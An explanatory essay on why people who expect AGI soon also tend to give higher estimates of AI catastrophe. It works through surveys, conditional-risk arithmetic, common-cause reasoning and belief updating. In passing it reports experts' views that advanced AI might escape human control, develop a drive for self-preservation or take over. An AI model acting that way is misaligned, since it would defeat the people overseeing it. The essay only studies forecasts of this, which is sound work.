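# Shared beliefs behind short AI timelines and high estimates of AI catastrophe

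## What are AI timelines and risk estimates, and what could link them?

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A risk estimate, often called P(doom), is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It means little unless the person specifies which outcome they mean and by what date. In principle, a person could combine any timeline with any risk estimate, but people who expect AGI soon often also think it is likely to end in catastrophe.

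The reasons for that pattern matter to people whose timelines have just changed, because they need to know whether to worry more as well, and by how much. Many people's timelines changed in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI itself. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

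### AGI and timelines

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg came up with the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure a system's progress toward AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult as its standard and tests ten cognitive abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score.

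The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and of people with strong forecasting records, used a much stricter standard in spring 2026. It defined AGI as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A person could, without contradiction, think that AGI in the well-educated-adult sense is very near and that AGI in the panel's sense is twenty years off.

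The panel's answers also show how easily people misread a timeline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. So 2050 is the middle of the distribution only for worlds where AGI does come this century. Once the other 20% goes back in, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (Roughly, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

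Even without that complication, a single year leaves out much of a forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, who had published a distribution that peaked in 2028. Kokotajlo gave AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% range that ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Calling such a timeline "short" means that most of the probability falls within about a decade. Ord also credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, which is about what many people with "long" timelines expect now.

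Forecasters also differ about which event they are timing. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system has some capability, until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. A timeline for AI takeover already includes a risk estimate, so comparing it with the same person's estimate of catastrophe would show a link that comes only from how the timeline is defined.

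### The arithmetic of a risk estimate

The simplest way to build a risk estimate takes two steps. One estimates the chance that AGI arrives by some date, then the chance of catastrophe if it does, and multiplies:

risk by a deadline = chance of AGI by the deadline × chance of catastrophe given that arrival

Toby Ord calculated AI risk from a timeline estimate in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century at about 50%. If they do, Ord saw an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future, and so a 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying 50% by 20% gives a 10% risk that humanity loses control of its future, which need not mean that everyone dies.

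The 20% in that calculation is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, or given that it arrives by a stated date. The multiplication leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI might cause, and it is only accurate if any catastrophe follows AGI soon enough to fall before the deadline. Neither simplification matters much for a first look.

Now suppose a person reads the news and comes to expect AGI sooner, but learns nothing about how dangerous it would be. Their estimate of conditional risk stays at 20%. The figures below are invented, although the earlier timeline is close to the expert panel's for 2050 and 2100.

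| Deadline | AGI by then, old timeline | Risk, old timeline | AGI by then, new timeline | Risk, new timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| 2050 | 40% | 8% | 75% | 15% |
| 2100 | 80% | 16% | 95% | 19% |

Every risk estimate has gone up, even though the person's beliefs about what AGI would do have not changed. The size of the rise depends on the deadline. Risk by 2035 goes up fivefold, while risk by 2100 goes up by less than a fifth, because AGI would probably have arrived by then on the old timeline too. If conditional risk stays at 20%, total risk cannot exceed 20% on any timeline. Someone who was already nearly sure of AGI this century, and who now expects it in 2030 rather than 2045, has almost no arithmetical reason to raise their risk estimate for 2100.

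This is why an estimate without a date is hard to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both figures define a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Two people who quoted them without the dates could seem to disagree when they held the same view.

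Dividing a risk estimate by the chance of arrival gives the risk conditional on arrival, provided that both numbers rest on the same assumptions, which they often do not. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Christiano also gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within that year. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives a conditional risk near 30%, but the one-in-three estimate assumes that developers do not slow down, while the 10% allows for a slowdown. Christiano thinks the risk is significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed, so the conditional risk must be above 30% (assuming that only a superintelligence could take over).

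### Three possible sources of a link

People with short timelines might also estimate a higher *conditional* risk for reasons beyond the arithmetic. Early arrival might itself add danger, a single underlying belief might lead to both estimates, or people might pick up both from the same social circle.

Short timelines could directly raise the risk of catastrophe if early arrival makes AI more dangerous. The usual argument is that researchers would have fewer years to learn how to control advanced AI, and governments would have fewer years to write rules and build the bodies that enforce them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches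 or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median estimate was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

Some of that fivefold gap must come from the arithmetic above, since AGI may not arrive before 2100 in the slow scenario. For arithmetic to explain the whole gap, the chance of AGI by 2100 in the slow scenario would have to be near 20%, about a fifth of the chance in the rapid one, where something like AGI exists by 2030. The same institute's panel had put the overall chance at 80% a few weeks before. Slow progress should lower that figure, though hardly to 20%, so most of the gap probably comes from higher conditional risk in the rapid scenario. Even that higher risk need not all be a direct effect of having less time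 to prepare. If AI went from assistant to superhuman within a few years, people would have learned something about how easy intelligence is to build and how suddenly it can improve, and that knowledge could raise a risk estimate on its own.

A common cause is a factor that influences two things and so makes them vary together, even if neither affects the other. For example, days with high ice-cream sales also have more drownings because hot weather leads more people to buy ice cream and to swim.

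Suppose half the days of a year are hot. Ice-cream sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days, and the chance of a drowning is 10% on a hot day and 2% on a cool day. Someone who knows only that sales were high today should put the chance of a drowning at 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. If sales were low, the chance is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. High sales therefore look like a strong warning sign, but someone who knows the day is hot will say 10% whatever the sales figures are. Heat *screens off* drownings from ice cream, which means that once the temperature is known, sales give no more information about drownings.

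Suppose instead that ice cream gave swimmers cramp. Then, among equally hot days, those with higher ice cream sales would have more drownings, and this remaining link would be the direct effect of ice cream.

The same test applies to AI. It checks whether, among people who agree about some deep question, such as how hard general intelligence is to build, those with shorter timelines still have higher estimates of conditional risk. If they do not, that belief accounts for the whole link. If they do, either early arrival matters in itself or there is another common cause that nobody has measured. The answer matters in practice because delaying AGI by ten years would not reduce the risk if a shared belief is the only reason the two estimates go together, but it would help if early arrival is part of the danger.

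Social influence can also cause both beliefs, without giving a reason for either. For example, a newcomer to a forum or group of colleagues where most people expect advanced AI around 2030 and think catastrophe is pretty likely may adopt both views. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence for either estimate, because many members got their views from each other.

A person's mood could have a similar effect with no community involved. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, started from a survey of climate experts in which those most worried about climate damage, and least confident in current efforts to limit it, were also the most opposed to deliberately cooling the planet. One might have expected the reverse. Heninger guessed that the experts answered each question from a general sense of how bad things were. The same may happen with AI, where there is no obvious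 connection between when it will arrive, how hard it is to teach values to a machine and how hard it is to govern AI research. Heninger admitted to having no good evidence and suggested asking AI safety researchers many such questions to see whether all their answers move together.

### Differences between people and changes of mind

The link across people is how much risk estimates differ between people with different timelines. The update within a person is how much one person's risk estimate should change when their timeline changes. The two are easy to confuse, but the link can be large even if the update is small.

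In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance, and the researcher Ege Erdil around 20%, that AI improving AI will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. If Erdil accepted Kokotajlo's timeline, they would still disagree about how the systems would treat people. Erdil would, however, have to raise any estimate of the risk of catastrophe by a near date, and perhaps raise it further because there would be less time to prepare.

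Whether a person should also revise their estimate of the danger depends on why their timeline changed. If it shortened because companies are building data centres faster than expected, their beliefs about the nature of intelligence can stay the same. But Lifland and colleagues shortened theirs mainly on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. That evidence bears on how quickly AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it, so it could reasonably change a person's view of the danger too. Someone who changed their timeline only because respected friends did has weaker grounds for doing so, and should ask what evidence the friends had.

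### Candidate drivers

Several beliefs and habits of thought, called drivers here, could lead people to both short timelines and high risk estimates. One is the idea that intelligence comes from a compact algorithm rather than a large collection of separate skills, so somebody may find it soon and the resulting system may improve abruptly. Another is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that more computation and data, with roughly current methods, will lead to general intelligence. This supports short timelines, but its bearing on risk is less clear. Many people also reason from evolution. They argue that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because a blind process did. They also point out that evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans who use contraception, so engineers may not get the goals they train for.

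A fourth candidate is the software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better systems improve it further. This loop would bring AGI sooner and leave less time to react once it arrives. People also disagree about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent can achieve with each increase in its cognitive ability. High returns would make AI both a faster researcher and a stronger opponent.

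A person's forecasting method may affect both estimates as much as any belief about AI does. Someone who forecasts from how often similar things happened in the past will tend to find both imminent AGI and catastrophe improbable, while someone who reasons step by step from a model of how AI works can conclude that both are likely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view that links long timelines with low risk. They expect AI to transform society slowly, as earlier general technologies did, because people and institutions take time to adapt, and they think this gives people time to manage it.

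## Do short timelines and high risk estimates go together?

Among people who work on AI safety, short timelines and high risk estimates go together, but only loosely. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) asked attendees for both estimates, and 59 let them publish their answers. For the timeline, each person gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. This includes physical jobs such as construction, and it concerns what AI could do, whether or not employers adopt it. For the risk, each person gave the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause.

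The median year was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People disagreed far more about the risk. The median estimate was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

People who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between the year and the risk was −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring this shows that, assuming a straight-line relationship, about 6% of the variation in risk estimates goes with variation in the expected year.

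The standard deviation of the risk estimates was about 24 percentage points, so someone whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average (perhaps four years, given how closely the dates cluster) gave a risk about 6 points higher on average (0.25 × 24). Even that is uncertain with only 59 people. If they were a random sample of leaders in the field, the 95% confidence interval for r would run from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or absent.

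Differences in how likely people thought AGI was to arrive before 2100 can explain little of this link. Nobody at the summit gave a median arrival date later than 2045, so almost everyone should have thought AGI very likely by 2100. The rest of the link must come mostly from different views of how dangerous AGI would be, or of dangers unrelated to AI.

### How the choice of people hides a link

A real link can look weak in a group whose members differ little on one of the things being compared. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but it is a much weaker predictor of who scores the most points among professional players, who are nearly all tall. The summit attendees' timelines were similarly close together. Half of their dates fell within five years, whereas in a 2023 survey of AI researchers the middle half of the dates for full automation of all occupations ran from about 2045 to some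 time after 2120.

If the attendees' forecast dates had been spread twice as widely, and each extra year had still gone with the same average difference in estimated risk, the correlation would have been about −0.46 and the shared variance about 21% instead of 6%.

People also choose to work on AI safety partly because of their timelines and risk estimates. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 might join the field with a risk estimate of 15%, because the problem seems urgent. Someone who expects it in 2045 might join only if they think catastrophe is fairly likely. People with long timelines and low risk estimates mostly work in other fields, so they aren't invited to the summit. Including their answers would make the link between short timelines and high risk estimates look stronger.

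One critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, which the critic put at perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers had also circulated memos arguing for some of the priorities the survey then asked about, though one organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The memos would mostly have affected the answers about priorities, but the choice of attendees could also have affected the correlation between timelines and risk estimates. If attendees already shared most of the beliefs that might drive both estimates, the correlation among them would be weak even if those beliefs were a common cause. A narrow spread of dates would also weaken the correlation, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

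Responses to another question in the same survey suggest that the link may be stronger for AI in particular. Attendees rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. Those who gave 2032 or earlier as their median leaned towards more effort, and those with later dates leaned substantially towards less. This is only indirect evidence about risk, because a person can think a danger is large but already gets enough attention.

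### Researchers outside AI safety

Machine learning researchers who do not work on safety have a much wider range of views, so any link should be easier to see among them. Heninger looked for one in a 2022 survey of such researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The most relevant comparison was between each person's probability of human-level AI within ten years and their probability of human extinction from losing control of such AI. Heninger also compared timelines with beliefs about takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to far more capable AI. One of those comparisons was between the probability of human-level AI within 20 years and the probability that AI vastly smarter than humans follows within two years.

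None of the pairs looked correlated. Heninger did not know whether this meant that the researchers were reasoning from several detailed models of the future or that they had no model at all.

This was a spot check, and Heninger reported no coefficients. A scatter plot with a correlation of 0.25 looks much like a shapeless cloud, so someone looking at the plots could easily miss a link as large as the one among the summit attendees. The researchers' timelines were also noisy. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half of the participants for the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other half for the chance of such machines within 10, 20 and 40 years. As in earlier surveys, people asked about the full automation of occupations gave significantly later dates than people asked about tasks. A researcher's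 answer therefore depends partly on which question they got, and mixing the versions would weaken any correlation with risk.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a sharper contrast, this time between professions. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and surveyed 111 experts in all. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used AGI to mean AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

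Safety researchers agreed most with the statement that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. These answers don't measure timelines directly, but someone who thinks today's methods are enough has a reason to expect AGI sooner. Safety researchers also disagreed most with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

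The contrast fits the idea that the two beliefs go together, but it is based on very few people. All of the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers divided by seven (3.57 is 25 ÷ 7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most had come through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The larger samples of academics and people in industry fit the pattern less well. People in industry were slightly less likely than academics to agree that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but slightly more likely to call the risks overstated.

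That statement about distance is also a poor measure of timelines, because a person's answer depends on both when they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it would be. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 and thinks it would be extremely dangerous might disagree as strongly as someone who expects it next year.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also tended to know less of the AI safety literature. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

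Field's "timelines" variable records when people think humanity *should* build AGI, from never to as fast as possible, not when they expect it to be built. Experts who saw AI as a tool preferred shorter timelines in this sense. The result shows only that people who worry less are happier for AGI to come soon, but it is easy to misread as evidence that people who expect AGI soon worry less.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a vivid near-term scenario, and another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Concern about AI rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance. Field did not ask when participants expected AGI, so the experiment does not show whether a reader whose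 timeline shortened would have become more worried.

### What experts say when the pace is fixed

A forecaster can also estimate the risk separately for each of several speeds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to do this in its survey of May and June 2026, which gave medians of 2% and 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The same people answered for both speeds, so differences in temperament or background between respondents cannot explain the gap. The full set of medians, for the same definition of catastrophe, follows.

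| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

As the deadline moves back, the ratio falls at first but then stays at 5 for another half-century. If slow progress only postponed the danger, the ratio would keep falling towards 1, because the slow world would eventually build AGI and face the same risk. The median expert therefore seems to think that a world with slow progress in the 2020s is safer in the long run. Some of the gap could still come from worlds in which slow progress means no AGI this century. The medians are also suspiciously round numbers, so the steady ratio is weak evidence.

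The panel's forecasts of catastrophe from any cause help to test whether general pessimism explains the gap. In the rapid scenario, the median chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%, which implies a total risk of 6 or 7% given an AI risk of 2%. Subtracting the AI risk leaves roughly 5% for other causes in both scenarios, although medians of different questions do not subtract exactly.

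Imagining rapid AI progress seems to have made little difference to how gloomy experts were about pandemics and nuclear war. If they were answering from a general sense of how bad things are, as Heninger suspected people might, it should have made them gloomier about those risks too.

However, the institute claims only that the scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, so the fivefold gap does not measure how much danger speed itself adds. Some of the gap may reflect what people would learn from rapid progress about how easy intelligence is to build.

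The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 and leave each expert to imagine how it got there. A better question would change only the date, for example by supposing that a chip shortage delayed the same systems by ten years. The difference between an expert's risk estimates with and without the delay would be much closer to the direct effect of early arrival.

### Pace and consequences in economic forecasts

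People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe might disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive or about what it will do once it arrives. Economists can disagree about growth for the same two reasons, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each contributes to their disagreement. The study surveyed 69 economists, along with AI professionals, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) overall and under each scenario. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, they gave a 10th and a 90th percentile as well as a median.

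Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers. The economists had not given percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers combined the two and calculated the distribution that would make the combined scenario consistent with the overall forecast. They then pooled all the economists' forecasts and divided the total variance into four parts. The table below shows these parts for growth in 2030. Its last column gives the square root of each part, a typical size in percentage points of annual growth.

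| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace | 78.7% | 1.3 points |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% | 0.6 points |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 0.3 points |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About 98% of the variance from disagreement between economists concerns how AI will affect growth, and about 2% concerns how fast AI will progress.

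The economists disagreed about the pace of AI progress. A quarter gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because they thought the pace would matter little for growth by 2030. Their median forecast was 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds less than 0.2 points to expected growth.

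Several features of the method could make disagreement about pace look too small. Each scenario bundled research, coding, creative work and robotics together, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have had quite different AI in mind, and that difference would count as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the distortion is limited, because the economists' written reasons suggest they read the scenarios in broadly similar ways. The researchers also left out between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, because the distributions fitted for them were mathematically inconsistent.

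Tom Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, had reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The forecasts he collected in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) do make very different assumptions about AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and predicted that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would automate everything within 20 years, and got growth of about 18% a year.

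These published forecasts differ much more about AI than the economists in the survey did. When people mostly agree on one question, as the summit attendees did, their answers to it can explain little of their disagreement on another. Cunningham could therefore be right about the most extreme forecasts, and Karger and colleagues right about most economists. But differences over AI do not fully explain the extreme forecasts. When Karger and colleagues told economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was still only 3.5% a year.

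None of this measures the risk of catastrophe, and pace could matter more for risk than for growth. The expert panel's risk estimate is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow (10% against 2%), whereas the economists' growth forecast is less than twice as high. Suppose everyone accepted the panel's figures. By a rough calculation that treats moderate progress as slow, a person who gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance should put the risk by 2100 at about 2.5%, and one who gives it a 20% chance should put it at 3.6%. Even a person certain of slow progress and a person certain of rapid progress would differ by only 8 percentage points.

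Actual disagreements are often larger than that. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of the same kind of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while forecasters with outstanding track records put it at 2.13%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes two other groups that stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe after working together to find the sources of their disagreement. For gaps that wide, people would have to disagree about how dangerous AI is at a given pace as well as how soon it will come.

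## How far should a change in timelines move a risk estimate?

How much a shorter timeline should change a risk estimate can differ tenfold depending on why the timeline got shorter. In the worked example below, which uses invented numbers, two people raise their probability that AGI arrives early from 50% to 74%. One has learned that companies are building more chips and should raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point, while the other has learned that intelligence is easier to build than they thought and should raise theirs by nearly 12.

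### Where a correlation comes from

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out the logic of common causes in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after Reichenbach's death. Two events A and B are positively correlated if P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), Reichenbach held that whenever this happens, A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. A common cause C must meet four conditions:

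- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations express screening off, and the inequalities mean that C makes both effects more likely. The four conditions imply that A and B are correlated, which is why a common cause can fully explain a correlation.

Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% after bad food and 10% otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the leading man is ill, the chance that the leading lady is also ill rises to 43%, because his illness makes bad food much more probable. If the company learns that he caught a bug from his nephew, her chance of being ill returns to 17%. In the same way, chip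 production can account for a shorter timeline without making any deeper belief about intelligence more likely to be true.

For quantities such as survey answers, there is a formula. Suppose each person's risk estimate depends on their timeline, on one driver, and on other influences unrelated to either:

risk = b × timeline + c × driver + noise

Here "timeline" is the probability a person gives to early arrival, and "driver" is the probability they give to some deeper belief. The direct effect is b, and c is how much the driver adds to risk when the timeline stays the same. A researcher who asks people only for timelines and risk estimates, and fits a straight line to the answers, will get this slope:

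slope across people = b + c × Cov(driver, timeline) / Var(timeline)

The covariance measures how far the driver and the timeline vary together, and the variance measures how widely timelines are spread. Their ratio is how much higher the driver is, on average, among people whose timelines are one unit longer. *Specification Error* (Williams, 2015) derives the formula in a few lines. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of risk and timeline divided by the variance of timelines, and substituting the first equation for risk splits this into the two terms above. The extra term is zero only if the driver has no effect on risk (c is zero) or is uncorrelated with timelines, and surveying more people does not shrink it.

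*OVB, Interactions, and the Bridge to OLS* (Scott Cunningham, 2026) applies the omitted-variable bias formula to 45 US occupations from the 1950 census. For each extra percentage point of high earners in an occupation, the share of people who rated it good or better was 1.08 points higher. Among occupations with equal education, it was only 0.60 points higher. Each extra point of high-school graduates went with a rating 0.546 points higher, and occupations with one more point of high earners had about 0.88 more points of graduates, so 0.599 + 0.546 × 0.88 gives back the 1.08. (The slides mistakenly multiply by 0.595, the slope of income on education, instead of 0.88, which accounts for only two-thirds of the gap.) The formula is pure algebra, as Cunningham stresses, so calling b a causal effect requires a separate argument that no other driver is missing.

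### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the driver is the hypothesis that general intelligence rests on a compact algorithm, though the arithmetic would be the same for any other hypothesis. The example assumes that AGI is certain to arrive at some point, and "early" means before a date such as 2035. The risk estimate covers catastrophe at any time, so earlier AGI doesn't raise it merely by leaving more time for a catastrophe before a cutoff date.

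| | If the driver is true | If the driver is false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| AGI arrives early | 80% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives early | 35% | 6% |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives late | 25% | 3% |

The probability of early arrival is 50%. The total risk is 0.40 × 35% + 0.10 × 25% + 0.10 × 6% + 0.40 × 3%, or 18.3%. Early arrival itself adds 10 percentage points of risk if the driver is true and 3 if it is false, but the driver matters much more.

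Now suppose a person learns that companies are building far more chips than expected. If intelligence is simple, AGI was likely to come early anyway, so the chips only raise that probability from 80% to 90%. If intelligence is complicated, computing power matters more, and the probability rises from 20% to 58%. The person still thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligence is simple, so the overall probability of early AGI is now 74%, and the risk estimate is 19.4%.

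Suppose instead that the news is about the driver and raises its probability from 50% to 90%. The probability of early arrival again rises to 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), but the risk becomes 30.1%. The table shows how the probability shifts in each case, and its last column shows the result of keeping the old conditional risks.

| Possible world | Chance of catastrophe | At the start | After chip news | After driver news | Old conditional risks kept |
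|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver true, AGI early | 35% | 40% | 45% | 72% | 59% |
| Driver true, AGI late | 25% | 10% | 5% | 18% | 5% |
| Driver false, AGI early | 6% | 10% | 29% | 2% | 15% |
| Driver false, AGI late | 3% | 40% | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| **Total risk** | | **18.3%** | **19.4%** | **30.1%** | **23.5%** |

Chip news mostly moves probability from late arrival to early arrival in worlds where the driver is false, and both outcomes are fairly safe. A 24-point change in the timeline therefore adds only 1.1 points of risk, a slope of about 0.045. When driver news causes the same change in the timeline, it adds 11.8 points of risk, a slope of 0.49.

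Comparing people also gives the larger slope. If two people accept every number in the first table except the probability of the driver, which one puts at 90% and the other at 10%, their probabilities of early arrival are 74% and 26%, and their risk estimates are 30.1% and 6.5%. They differ by 48 points on early arrival and about 23.5 on risk, a slope of 0.49. The formula gives the same result. Going from certainty that the driver is false to certainty that it is true raises early arrival by 60 points and risk by 29.4. At 0.045 per point, the earlier arrival accounts for 2.7 of those 29.4 points, and the remaining 26.7 make c about 0.267. Timelines here differ only because of the driver, so the ratio of covariance to variance is 1 ÷ 0.6, and the slope is 0.045 + 0.267 ÷ 0.6, or 0.49.

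Someone who used the slope across people to update their risk estimate on the chip news would therefore add about eleven times too much, though that slope would be right for the driver news.

The slope across people can even understate how much someone should update. Suppose people also disagree about chip production, and this disagreement accounts for half of the variance in their timelines. The ratio in the formula is then half as large, and the slope across people falls to about 0.27. The right slope for driver news is still 0.49, so someone in that population who gets such news should update almost twice as much as the slope across people suggests.

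### Keeping the old conditional risks

Changing only the probabilities of early and late AGI, while keeping the risk conditional on each, gives an estimate that is too high after chip news and too low after driver news. At the start, the risk was 29.2% if AGI arrived early and 7.4% if it arrived late. Weighting these by the new probabilities of 74% and 26% gives 23.5% in both cases.

This shortcut is known as Jeffrey conditionalization, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

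new risk = new P(early) × old P(catastrophe | early) + new P(late) × old P(catastrophe | late)

In *Decision*, Jeffrey recommends the rule for experiences that change a probability without making anything certain. He describes walking down Broadway with his wife and slowly realising that a man they saw was Mayor Dinkins, although no single observation settled it. News about timelines is usually like this, since it shifts estimates of the date without settling it. The rule requires the conditional probabilities to stay the same, a condition Jeffrey calls rigidity. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey did not think that this condition always holds.

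The risk given early arrival doesn't stay fixed in either case here. After the chip news, it drops from 29.2% to 23.6%, because abundant computing power is now the cause in many more of the worlds where AGI arrives early. After the driver news, it rises to 34.2%, and the risk given late arrival more than doubles, from 7.4% to 18.2%. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes the general problem, which is that ordinary updating goes wrong when a person who learns that something is true also changes their mind about how it came to be true.

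*A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize* (Schwan and Stern, 2017) uses causal diagrams to distinguish cases where Jeffrey conditionalization is rational from cases where it is not. In a diagram of this example, arrows run from chips and from the driver to early arrival, and from early arrival and the driver to catastrophe. News about the driver affects the probability of catastrophe by a route that does not pass through early arrival. News about chips does too, though less obviously, because abundant chips offer another explanation for early AGI and so make early AGI weaker evidence for the driver.

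Keeping the old conditional risks is right when the news is only about when AGI will arrive and reveals nothing else about why. A tip from someone with an excellent record of predicting dates, who gives no reasons, comes close to this. Even then, the rule raises the probability that intelligence is simple from 50% to about 64%, because early AGI would be evidence for it.

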